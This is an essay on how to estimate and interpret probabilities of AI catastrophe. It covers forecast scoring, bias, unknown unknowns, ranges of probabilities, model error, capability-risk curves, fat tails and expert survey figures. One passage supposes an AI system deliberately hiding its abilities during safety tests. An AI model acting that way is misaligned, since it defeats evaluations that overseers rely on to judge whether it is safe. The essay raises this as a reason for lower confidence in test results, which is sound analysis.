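People often trust a forecaster whose past predictions have done well, even if the forecaster can't explain them. To measure this, let *p* be the probability that someone gave to an event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two common scores are the Brier score from Lewis's example and the logarithmic score:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

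Logarithmic score = ln(*p*) if the event happened, or ln(1 − *p*) if it didn't

A perfect forecast gets a Brier score of zero and a logarithmic score of zero. Worse forecasts have higher Brier scores and more negative logarithmic scores. Someone who gives an event an 80% probability gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a logarithmic score of −0.22 if it happens, and 0.64 and −1.61 if it doesn't.

If an event's true chance is one in a million and a forecaster says 1%, the forecaster has overstated the risk by a factor of 10,000. The event almost certainly won't happen, and the forecaster will then get a Brier score of 0.0001 and a log score of −0.01, both very close to the perfect score of 0.

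Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters answer different sets of questions, and the true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both forecasters know every true probability. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, to have a 95% chance that the more accurate forecaster scores better.

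So many forecasts are needed because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred. On those questions, the average gap between their scores is roughly 0.01 on the logarithmic score and 0.0001 on the Brier score, so over all questions it is roughly 0.0001 and 0.000001. Luck makes each forecaster's average score vary by about √(0.1/*N*) after *N* forecasts. To distinguish the gap from luck, *N* has to be around 1 divided by the square of the gap, which is 10⁸ for the logarithmic score and 10¹² for the Brier score. These are only orders of magnitude, and a fuller calculation gives about two billion and two trillion.

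However, much of this luck comes from giving the forecasters different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would be identical on 99% of them, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough with either score. People can also detect exaggerated estimates of rare events without comparing forecasters, if they have enough similar events to check. If 300 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them does, so seeing none is evidence that the 1% forecasts were too high. There aren't enough events similar to human extinction to check estimates of it this way, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds there.

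Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that may provide some events to check forecasts against. Harford explains that its AI forecasters predict disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the loss of a tenth of humanity. People can compare the forecasts of smaller disasters with what happens. Forecasters who are accurate about a thousand deaths may not be accurate about a billion, for the same reason that titotal distrusts the terrorism trend.

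### Why the estimates might be too high

The logarithmic score penalizes underestimates severely. Anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, which later forecasts can't offset. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that uncertain forecasters have an incentive to report the high end of their range. More precisely, the incentive is to report the mean. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report about 0.5%, which is 50 times the lower figure and half the higher one. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may be closer to what we mean by a person's true belief. But expected harm depends on the mean, as it did for the insurer of the badly wired houses, so the score encourages forecasters to report the number needed to estimate expected harm.

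Their point that the people making the estimates may be biased is more worrying. Many people go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can show commitment. Forecasters often belong to effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks very seriously. A few elections would reveal whether election forecasters were biased towards incumbents, but there is no comparable check on forecasts of extinction. Few people changed their minds in a 2022 forecasting tournament on such risks, even though the organisers paid them to persuade one another. Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove a bias that most of them share.

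Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are also reasons to expect underestimates, but leave them out because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict AI. titotal mentions that people tend to assume the future will resemble the present, and that they avoid information that might make them feel doomed. Selection could also lower survey estimates, since people who expect AI to kill everyone may refuse to build it and so be missing from surveys of AI researchers. The size of these biases hasn't been measured, so we can't correct an estimate for them.

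titotal also describes an error that starts with modesty. Ed, an imaginary friend, knows little about volcanoes, so when someone asks for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, he thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't. He says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so he is too high by a factor of about 700. Anyone who treats ignorance as a reason never to go below 5% will make this mistake about nearly every rare event. The example doesn't show that 5% is too high for AI, because here geologists had a better number for Ed to look up.

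### In defence of giving a number

Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer terms. One reader may take "negligible" to mean 1%, and another may take it to mean one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar complaint about numbers. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. But they would not have known what she believed if she had only called herself an optimist.

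Hickman gives an example in which a sceptic puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and a more worried person puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises the estimate to one in a thousand, while the worried person, who had given it an 80% chance, moves only to 10.2%. The size of each change reflects how likely each person had thought the attack was.

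The sceptic's numbers break Carlsmith's limit because they include a 1% chance that the estimate will rise a thousandfold. Nobody could have caught this error if the two had only said "unlikely" and "more worried". This supports Hickman's case, although consistent numbers can still be wrong.

Hickman also points to a forecast that did well without an obvious reference class. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% by late January and to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This is only one success, and the question was settled within weeks, whereas forecasters of AI catastrophe may never learn whether their estimates were good.

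Hickman would decide whom to trust by looking at who has been right about AI in the short run. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasting AI milestones makes sense. A good record on milestones should help with the part of a risk estimate that concerns how capable AI will become, but it is much weaker evidence about the chance of catastrophe at a given level of capability.

Aryeh Englander objected, in a comment on the essay, that unreliable estimates also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but it is unclear how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked whether those policies should also help if the risk is high. A government that doesn't know the risk can use their principle about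 justifying restrictions to decide what to do, but the principle gives no reason to think the risk is low.

Another reader asked what p(doom) assumes about people's efforts to prevent doom. Astronomers can state the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth if nobody deflects it. With AI there is no such baseline, because companies make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A forecaster can still estimate the risk separately under two specified policies, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here. But the lack of a baseline is a good reason to distrust any single figure that doesn't state which policies it assumes.

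### Why people want these forecasts

Harford lists several uses for forecasts besides helping people make decisions. They make good small talk, and they attract attention, which forecasts of AI catastrophe may draw away from nuclear war and pandemics. They can also build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, tried to apply Newton's ideas to the economy without much success, but he did well by advertising the predictions that came true. Harford also retells a story in which Louis XI planned to execute an astrologer who had correctly predicted a death at his court. The king asked the astrologer to predict his own death, and the astrologer said he would die three days before the king.

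A forecast made for attention or reputation may still be right, but if its main purpose is to signal alarm, the exact figure adds little. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the Center for AI Safety's public statement on the risk of extinction, but they prefer it to such forecasts because it was blunt and contained no numbers.

### Allowing for what one doesn't understand

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty that people cannot attach probabilities to, now called Knightian uncertainty. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term for possible gaps in a person's understanding of the world that they cannot account for directly. He thinks many arguments about AI go wrong because some people allow for such gaps in the probabilities they state and others don't.

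Suppose a speaker's arguments imply a 90% chance of doom, but the speaker sees a 60% chance that their whole picture of the future is mistaken in some way they can't foresee. That leaves 36% for doom, 4% for survival and 60% for the unknown. Ngo thinks it would be best to report all three numbers. In practice, people often add the unknown 60% to whichever outcome they think doesn't need proving. Speakers with the same beliefs about AI may therefore report a 36% chance of doom if they think doom needs proving, 96% if they think survival does, or 90% if they ignore the unknown part.

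Ngo describes a conversation in which one person puts the chance of doom at 90% and another answers that nobody can predict the future that well. They never discuss the reasons for expecting doom, and both end up frustrated. He says this kept happening in his own debate with Yudkowsky. He advises people to describe their reasoning instead, for example by saying that they see hardly any plausible ways for humanity to survive. A listener can then ask about those ways without first agreeing on how much to allow for the unknown.

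One reader thought Ngo was treating a real disagreement as a misunderstanding, since people such as Cowen think AI calls for a different kind of reasoning from Yudkowsky's. Ngo accepted that the philosophical differences are deep but doubted that they matter much once people discuss the details of AI. He also thinks the unknown part of an estimate seldom changes what people should do, because they can't plan for possibilities they can't imagine.

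### Something not on the list

Ngo asks us to imagine someone 200 years ago trying to predict whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023. Even if they had compared physics with every science they knew or could imagine, they would have missed computer science. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), starting from Donald Rumsfeld's remarks about "unknown unknowns", point out that people can't judge the probability of a possibility they have never imagined.

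One way around this is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on the list", and give it its own probability. Ord's table does this with a row for unforeseen human-made hazards.

The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, ask whether it makes sense to reason this way. Their examples include Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904. Some people thought importing coal was a reasonable alternative, and nobody making the decision considered climate change. As Elmitt (2023) explains in a review of the book, the usual rule for updating probabilities applies when evidence rules out possibilities people already had in mind, not when they become aware of new ones.

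Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can understand a catch-all that covers every other way the world might be, because defining it would require a grasp of the full set of possibilities, which people lack. They defend a more modest version that covers whatever a person suspects they have left out. People often reason with such vague categories. For example, someone deciding whether to cycle to work can allow for "some unusual road incident" without listing collisions and swooping magpies.

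Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the reasoning with a trip to the beach. A person gives sunshine a 40% chance, cloud a 40% chance and any other weather a 20% chance, because they suspect they have forgotten a possibility. The forgotten possibility turns out to be mist. Steele and Stefánsson argue that if this person expects only to become more aware, and no less rational, the 20% they give to other weather should equal the average of the probabilities they might give it after learning what it includes. This extends the conservation of expected evidence to discoveries that nobody can yet describe.

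Contrary to Ngo's view, the catch-all can change a decision. Steele and Stefánsson consider a policymaker who could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Spraying is better than not spraying for every outcome the policymaker can list, but the policymaker may still reasonably refuse if they think unforeseen side effects are likely enough and bad enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the listed outcomes have a 95% chance and an average benefit of 10, while the catch-all has a 5% chance and an average loss of 300. The expected result is 9.5 minus 15, or a loss of 5.5.

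But where would the 5% and the 300 come from? Steele and Stefánsson suggest that the policymaker could look at earlier technologies, and might conclude that their unforeseen effects were mostly harmful. Cowen could point in reply to the unforeseen benefits of printing. The catch-all for AI also has to include unforeseen ways to survive, such as Cappelen and colleagues' "other survival stories". Consistency requires the probabilities to add up to 1, but it doesn't determine how much probability the catch-all should get or how to divide it between rescue and disaster.

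Discovering a new possibility can also change the relative probabilities of old ones. Some theorists hold that these should stay the same, so that if sunshine and cloud were equally likely before anyone thought of mist, they should remain equally likely afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson accept this only when the discovery has no bearing on the comparison. Suppose a developer thinks that an AI system that has passed every safety test is nine times as likely to be safe as dangerous, and then realises that a system could deliberately hide its abilities during tests. The developer should probably lower that ratio.

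### Ranges in place of single numbers

Someone who can't decide how to divide the catch-all could give a range of probabilities. In the example based on Ngo's three numbers, the chance of doom would range from 36%, if the unknown part turned out entirely well, to 96%, if it turned out entirely badly. A range can also show how much a person knows, which a single number cannot. After ten thousand fair tosses, the range for heads would lie very close to 50%, while for the untested bent coin it might run from 10% to 90%.

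A range of probabilities is easy to use when every value in it leads to the same choice. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent a disaster that would cost $100 billion, and the chance of that disaster is between 0.1% and 10%. The expected loss is between $100 million and $10 billion. A $50 million precaution is worth buying at every probability in the range, and a $20 billion one at none. But a $2 billion precaution is worth buying only if the probability is above 2%, so the range doesn't settle whether to buy it.

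One way to break the deadlock is to choose whichever option has the best expected result under the least favourable probability. Following this rule means treating the risk of disaster as 10% and buying the $2 billion precaution. But such caution can lead people to turn down a certain profit. Suppose someone offers two tickets on the bent coin, one after the other, at $40 each. One ticket pays $100 on heads and the other pays $100 on tails. Under the least favourable probability, each ticket has a 10% chance of winning and is worth $10, so a person who considers them separately will refuse both. Together they cost $80 and are certain to pay $100. Anyone with a single probability for heads would buy at least one ticket, because at least one must be worth $50 or more.

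A very wide range of probabilities also makes it hard to learn from evidence. Evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe would raise a range of 0.1% to 10% to about 1% to 53%, but it would leave a range of 0% to 100% unchanged, because evidence cannot change a probability of 0% or 100%. A person who refuses to rule out any probability therefore cannot learn from tests of AI. Steele and Stefánsson think people can often compare options using imprecise values, but the range has to be narrow enough to favour one option.

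### Writing the scenarios first

Harford thinks the planners at the mainframe maker should have thrown away their graphs and hired a science-fiction writer. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes using stories first and then numbers. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Estimates based only on history leave out everything that hasn't happened yet, and people easily assume that the worst disaster so far is the worst possible.

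Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write a detailed story about one AI catastrophe, including who does what and what might have prevented it. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely the catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. The agency would combine these estimates with evidence from real events, publish the result and start on another story. The writers and underwriters would work independently, so that the people who invent a disaster don't also decide how probable it is.

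They take the idea from American terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind. No such attack has ever happened, but the government asked mainly about losses, which insurers can work out from what they know about buildings, businesses and injuries. The probability of such an attack is much harder to estimate, and for AI the underwriters would face the same lack of past cases and theory that Narayanan and Kapoor complain about.

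Turning many stories into one estimate is also difficult. The chance of a bomb on that exact corner at eleven o'clock on a particular Tuesday is practically zero, so the underwriters would have to use each story to represent a group of similar ones, without counting any twice. Vivid details may make a story more believable even though each added detail makes it less probable. Carpenter and colleagues expect their process to restrain excessive pessimism, because a structured story makes implausible disasters easier to spot. Finding out which effect is stronger would require testing real underwriters.

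Their mathematical model suggests that repeated rounds would give more complete and better calibrated estimates than history alone. It assumes that nobody forgets an imagined scenario and that each story contains everything the underwriters need. Even then, the process only adds to the list of imagined catastrophes, and nobody can tell from the list's length how many are still missing.

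## Which way doubt moves an estimate: the arithmetic

People who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe usually base the estimate on an argument, and any argument may contain a mistake. Allowing for mistakes raises some estimates and lowers others, and a short formula shows which.

Suppose physicists calculate a 1 in a billion chance that a new experiment will destroy the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) warn in *Probing the Improbable* against simply adopting such a figure, because it is the chance of disaster if the physicists' reasoning is sound. The chance that a seemingly sound argument has a hidden flaw is much more than 1 in a billion.

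The reasoning is either sound or flawed, and disaster could happen in both cases. Multiply the chance of each case by the chance of disaster in that case, and the two products add up to the overall chance:

P(disaster) = P(disaster given sound reasoning) × P(sound) + P(disaster given flawed reasoning) × P(flawed)

This is the same rule as the conservation of expected evidence, with the soundness of an argument in place of a piece of evidence.

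Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the physicists' reasoning is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is. Sound reasoning then contributes about 1 in a billion to the total, and flawed reasoning contributes 1 in 10 million. The overall chance is about 1 in 10 million, or 100 times the physicists' figure. If the Earth were destroyed, the physicists would almost certainly have made a mistake, because a one-in-a-billion accident is much less likely. Even a proof that disaster was impossible would barely lower the total, since it would remove only the 1 in a billion.

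To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues start with retractions. One statistical study of biomedical papers suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of them if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the share of papers with serious errors is probably higher.

Ord and colleagues also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, all of which have to be good enough:

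P(sound) = P(adequate theory) × P(adequate model given the theory) × P(correct calculations)

Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the theory of his day did not include radioactivity, which produces heat inside the planet. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 when a calculation went wrong because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Arguments about AI catastrophe seldom contain difficult calculations, so most of the doubt about them concerns the theory and the model.

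### The collider

Ord and colleagues tested their formula on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European physics laboratory CERN was about to start near Geneva. Some people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

An earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), had caused a similar scare. People feared it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause violent collisions all over the universe without destroying the stars. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. But the analysis took about 30 steps, and if each had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

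In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the safety case. The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a destroyed planet has no observers left, and all observers therefore find that their own planet has survived, however rare survival is. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, so the reassuring conclusion held. Bostrom later wrote that people have to include the chance of error in their first assessment of a risk when they calculate their final probability.

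Two physicists offered three arguments that black holes made by the LHC would not destroy the Earth, each of which would still help if the previous one failed. First, several theories predict that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once. Second, if they don't evaporate, cosmic rays would have made them too, without harming the Earth. The collider's black holes could be dangerous when those were harmless only if black holes can quickly lose their electric charge, which they probably can't. Third, if they can, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If the three arguments were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be 1 in a million. They share some physics, so the real gain from combining them is smaller.

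Ord and colleagues then calculated how small the risk would have to be. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people alive at the time. If society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety arguments were flawed, the chance of disaster if they were flawed would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought this too bold to assume without further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final.

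The weak point in their case is that nobody knew the chance of disaster if the arguments failed. Most mistakes in a safety calculation do not make the machine dangerous. Ord and colleagues accept something like this for trivial actions when they answer the objection that their method would forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but there is no plausible way for it to do so, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to. The collider was harder to judge because physicists had described ways it might cause harm.

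According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, though one of them gave a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰ at a conference. Nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to support a figure that small, so in practice the whole risk comes from the chance that the reasoning is wrong. The collider has since run for years without harm, but we would expect this whether the chance of disaster was 1 in a million or 1 in 10⁴⁰, so it doesn't show which estimate was better.

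### Near-certain doom, and estimates in the middle

Doubt lowers the estimate when someone has an argument that AI has a 99% chance of causing catastrophe but is only 80% sure that the argument is sound. If they would put the chance at 50% without the argument, their total is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 89%. If they would put it at 1%, their total is about 79%.

In general, doubt about an argument moves an estimate towards the fallback, which is whatever one would believe without the argument. The estimate moves by the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the distance between the argument's figure and the fallback. Shrinking a rough estimate towards a prior follows the same principle.

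| Estimate if the argument is sound | Chance that it is sound | Fallback | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 10% | 80% | 0.1% | 8% |
| 10% | 80% | 50% | 18% |
| 99% | 80% | 50% | 89% |
| 99% | 80% | 1% | 79% |

Doubt can raise an estimate of 1 in a billion much more than it can lower it, and the reverse is true of an estimate of 99%. But many estimates of AI catastrophe, including Ord's 1 in 10, are in between, and doubt can move those either way. Ord and colleagues say that for a moderately high risk the correction is negligible, perhaps the difference between 10% and 10.001%. That is true of arguments as reliable as those in physics, but the correction could be larger for AI, because few people would claim to be 99.9% sure of an argument about machines that don't exist yet.

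The argument between Alice and Bob is partly about their fallbacks. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* gives a worked example in which the estimate falls from 99% to 90%. Someone who was 80% sure of the argument for 99% would need a fallback of about 54% to end up at 90%. The fallback is this high because the example assumes that surprises about the first AGI would mostly make things worse. The drop of nine percentage points comes from specific lucky developments, such as regulation that delays AGI by ten years or faster progress in understanding how AI models work inside. Bob has a fallback near zero because he regards AI as one more new technology, and telling Alice that she might be wrong doesn't give her a reason to adopt his.

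Mild doubt can't bring a high estimate down far, because the overall estimate is never lower than the argument's figure multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. If an argument puts the risk at 99%, someone who gives it only a 20% chance of being sound must still put the risk at 19.8% or more. To get below 1%, they have to be about 99% sure that the argument is flawed. A sceptic can reasonably be that sure after finding a specific mistake, but a general feeling that the future is hard to predict is not enough.

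Very low estimates of AI risk have the same weakness as the estimates for the collider. Thorstad once gave a figure of one in five million. If there were a 1% chance that the reasoning behind such a figure was flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it was, the overall risk would be about 1 in 10,000, or 500 times higher. This correction applies only if the figure doesn't already allow for mistakes, and people rarely say whether theirs does.

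A common objection to taking small risks seriously is that it invites Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply works against someone who accepts those probabilities but thinks them too small to act on, though not against someone who thinks they are wrong.

### Doubt about capability

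An estimate can also depend on a guess about how capable AI will become. Suppose AI could reach one of three levels, and the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% at the lowest, 1% at the middle and 10% at the highest. Someone certain of the middle level should put the risk at 1%, but someone who thinks all three levels are equally likely should put it at the average, 3.7%. Both have the same central guess about capability, but the second person's uncertainty makes their estimate of the risk nearly four times as high.

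Now suppose the risks at the three capability levels are 1%, 8% and 10%. If we are certain of the middle level, the risk is 8%. If all three levels are equally likely, the risk is about 6.3%, so the same uncertainty about capability has lowered it.

What matters is whether going up one level adds more risk than going down one level removes. With three equally likely levels:

Change in the estimate = (risk added by going up − risk removed by going down) / 3

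In the first example, going up adds 9 percentage points and going down removes 0.9, so the estimate rises by 2.7 points. In the second, going up adds 2 points and going down removes 7, so the estimate falls by about 1.7 points.

On a graph of risk against capability, the first set of risks makes a convex curve, which gets steeper, and the second makes a concave curve, which flattens out. Spreading probability evenly to both sides of a central guess raises the average risk on a convex curve and lowers it on a concave one, a result called Jensen's inequality. Risks of 1%, 5% and 9% make a straight line, so spreading the probability leaves the average unchanged.

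No risk can go above 100%, so a curve that gets steeper must eventually flatten out, often forming an S shape. In this invented example with five levels, the forecaster gives equal chances to a central level and the levels just above and below it.

| Central level | Risk if certain of that level | Risk if unsure by one level either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | – |
| 2 | 5% | 12% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% |
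| 4 | 55% | 48% |
| 5 | 60% | – |

Two people could agree on every number in the middle column and still disagree about the effect of uncertainty, because they expect different levels of AI. Someone who expects AI to stop at level 2 should become more worried on realising they might be wrong by one level, while someone who expects level 4 should become less worried. Similarly, uncertainty should raise the risk estimate of someone who expects modest AI and fears only superintelligence, and lower the estimate of someone who expects superintelligence and thinks it almost always fatal.

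This assumes that capability is as likely to be one level higher as one level lower, which may not be true. A test can show that a system can do something, but a failed test doesn't prove that it can't. Suppose tests have shown that a system is at the middle level or above, and the two remaining levels are equally likely. The risk is then 5.5% with the first set of numbers and 9% with the second. Both are higher than the risk for a system known to be at the middle level, whatever the shape of the curve.

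Capability also has no natural unit. If we measure it by the length of the tasks an AI can finish, then 1, 10 and 100 hours are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale but not on a linear one. Changing the scale can turn a convex risk curve into a concave one, but it can't change the risk itself if the forecaster keeps the same probability for each outcome. So saying that risk rises "convexly" with capability means little unless one also says how capability is measured and how likely each level is.

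Risk might not keep rising with capability. If very capable systems helped people prevent accidents and attacks, the danger could be greatest at an intermediate level. For example, if the risks at low, intermediate and high capability were 1%, 10% and 4%, and each level were equally likely, the overall risk would be 5%. That is half the risk if capability were certain to be intermediate.

Drawing the curve for a real system requires working out how an ability leads to harm. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) complain that published estimates of AI risk mostly stop at measuring capability. They treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, which must also cover who might attack, what they would target and each step on the way to harm. They expect uncertainty about AI systems to persist as long as developers train them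 on data instead of designing their internal parts, because no one has a full blueprint of how such a system works. Forecasts made under different assumptions about capability offer some evidence on the shape of the curve, but they also rest on judgment.

### When the worst cases dominate

Doubt can raise the expected harm without changing the probability of catastrophe, by making the largest disasters more likely relative to smaller ones.

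If a disaster has a 10% chance of killing a million people, and each disaster ten times as large is a tenth as likely, then a million deaths at 10%, ten million at 1% and a hundred million at 0.1% each contribute 100,000 expected deaths. If a disaster ten times as large is instead a fifth as likely, each size contributes twice as much as the one before it. The expected toll then depends mainly on the largest and rarest disasters, which people know least about.

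A distribution has a thin tail if the probability of extreme values falls exponentially or faster, as in a bell curve, and a fat tail if it falls more slowly. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that ignorance itself makes tails fatter. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he derived what he called the "dismal theorem".

The theorem starts from the fact that people have to estimate a curve's spread from limited data. Suppose we have ten observations of something that follows a bell curve. If we knew the true centre and spread, the chance that the next value would be more than five spreads above the centre would be about 1 in 3.5 million. If we have only estimates from the ten observations, it is about 1 in 2,000. Even though the curve itself has a thin tail, our forecast of the next value has a fat one, because the true spread might be much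 larger than the observations suggest. More data makes the forecast's tail thinner, but it always stays fatter than a bell curve's.

Weitzman applied this to consumption about two centuries from now, after damage from climate change. He made the standard assumption that an extra unit of consumption is four times as valuable to someone who has half as much, so its value grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero. In his model, once losses are extreme enough, each further halving of consumption is almost as likely as the one before, but still makes an extra unit four times as valuable. The expected value of an extra unit in the future is therefore infinite, and so is the amount that people today should be willing to give up to provide one.

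Weitzman thought climate change fitted the theorem. He averaged 22 studies and found roughly a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by more than 7°C. To account for the carbon that warming might release from frozen soils and the seabed, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain" and argued that the uncertainty was a reason for more concern.

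William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only if the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of such losses falls more slowly than the harm grows. He developed the point in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

Nordhaus rejected the idea of unlimited harm with an example about asteroids. A society that accepted the idea would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even 1 in 10²⁰, which no real society would do. He also doubted that the tail was fat enough. From ice cores covering 400,000 years, he estimated that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the world by more than about 12°C. He also looked at the worst economic collapses in 188 countries since 1950, such as Liberia's, where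 output per person fell by 89% in ten years. He estimated that a collapse that leaves people with half as much as another collapse does is about 5 to 23 times rarer. If an extra unit becomes four times as valuable when people have half as much, as Weitzman assumed, the total is finite, though only just at the lower end of that range. These collapses also happened while the rest of the world could still trade and send aid, so they may be a poor guide to a global one.

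In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman answered that setting a limit on the loss easily removes the infinity, but that the result then depends on the limit chosen. Suppose, in his model, that there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If people value survival at 1,000 times their consumption, they should give up about 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. If they value it at 100 times, they should give up about 33%. Economists have rough estimates of what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death, but nobody knows the right figure for a civilisation.

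The two economists disagreed more about whether the expected loss could be infinite than about whether rare disasters matter. Nordhaus agreed that such disasters can strongly affect the best policy even when the expected loss is finite. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis should apply. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes about half or more of the expected loss from climate change to outcomes that each have a probability of 5% or less. He adds that most dangers people insure against, such as car crashes, are at least that unlikely in any given year.

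### The ceiling on deaths

Both economists briefly mentioned AI. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen hazards that might be as bad as a climate catastrophe, though he suspected climate change was the most serious. Nordhaus listed "robotic enslavement" among the exotic possibilities that justify paying attention to tails.

No disaster can kill more than the eight billion or so people alive, so the expected death toll from AI can't exceed that number multiplied by the probability of catastrophe. If someone already assumes that a catastrophe would kill everyone, doubt about its size can only lower the expected toll. For example, a 10% chance that AI kills all eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths. If that catastrophe is equally likely to kill everyone or only half of them, the figure falls to 600 million. In climate forecasts, doubt can raise the expected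 toll, because the expected outcome is far from extinction and a surprise could be much worse.

The limit disappears if we count the people who would have lived later. Ord and colleagues thought that losing all future generations might be the greatest part of the harm from destroying the Earth. If eight billion people were born every century for the next 10,000 centuries, extinction now would prevent 80 trillion lives. Humanity might last ten times longer, or only a few more centuries. Weitzman's problem then returns, because a small chance of an extremely long future can account for most of the average.

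Philosophers disagree about whether preventing a life is as bad as ending one. If the risk of extinction from AI were one in five million, someone who thinks it is as bad, and who accepts the figure of 80 trillion future lives, would still expect 16 million lives to be lost. Someone who counts only people alive today would expect about 1,600 deaths.

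## How much forecasts change with the AI capability assumed

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts and studies how accurate they are, has asked AI experts how likely a catastrophe is if AI progresses slowly and if it progresses rapidly. Their answers give two points on the curve that links capability to risk.

The experts belong to LEAP, a standing panel of 339 people from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts about AI every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel's ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It also went to members of the public and to superforecasters, who are generalists selected for an accurate record on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises the results.

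The survey defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The table shows the experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. The last row, for experts who assumed neither scenario, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

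| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Neither assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

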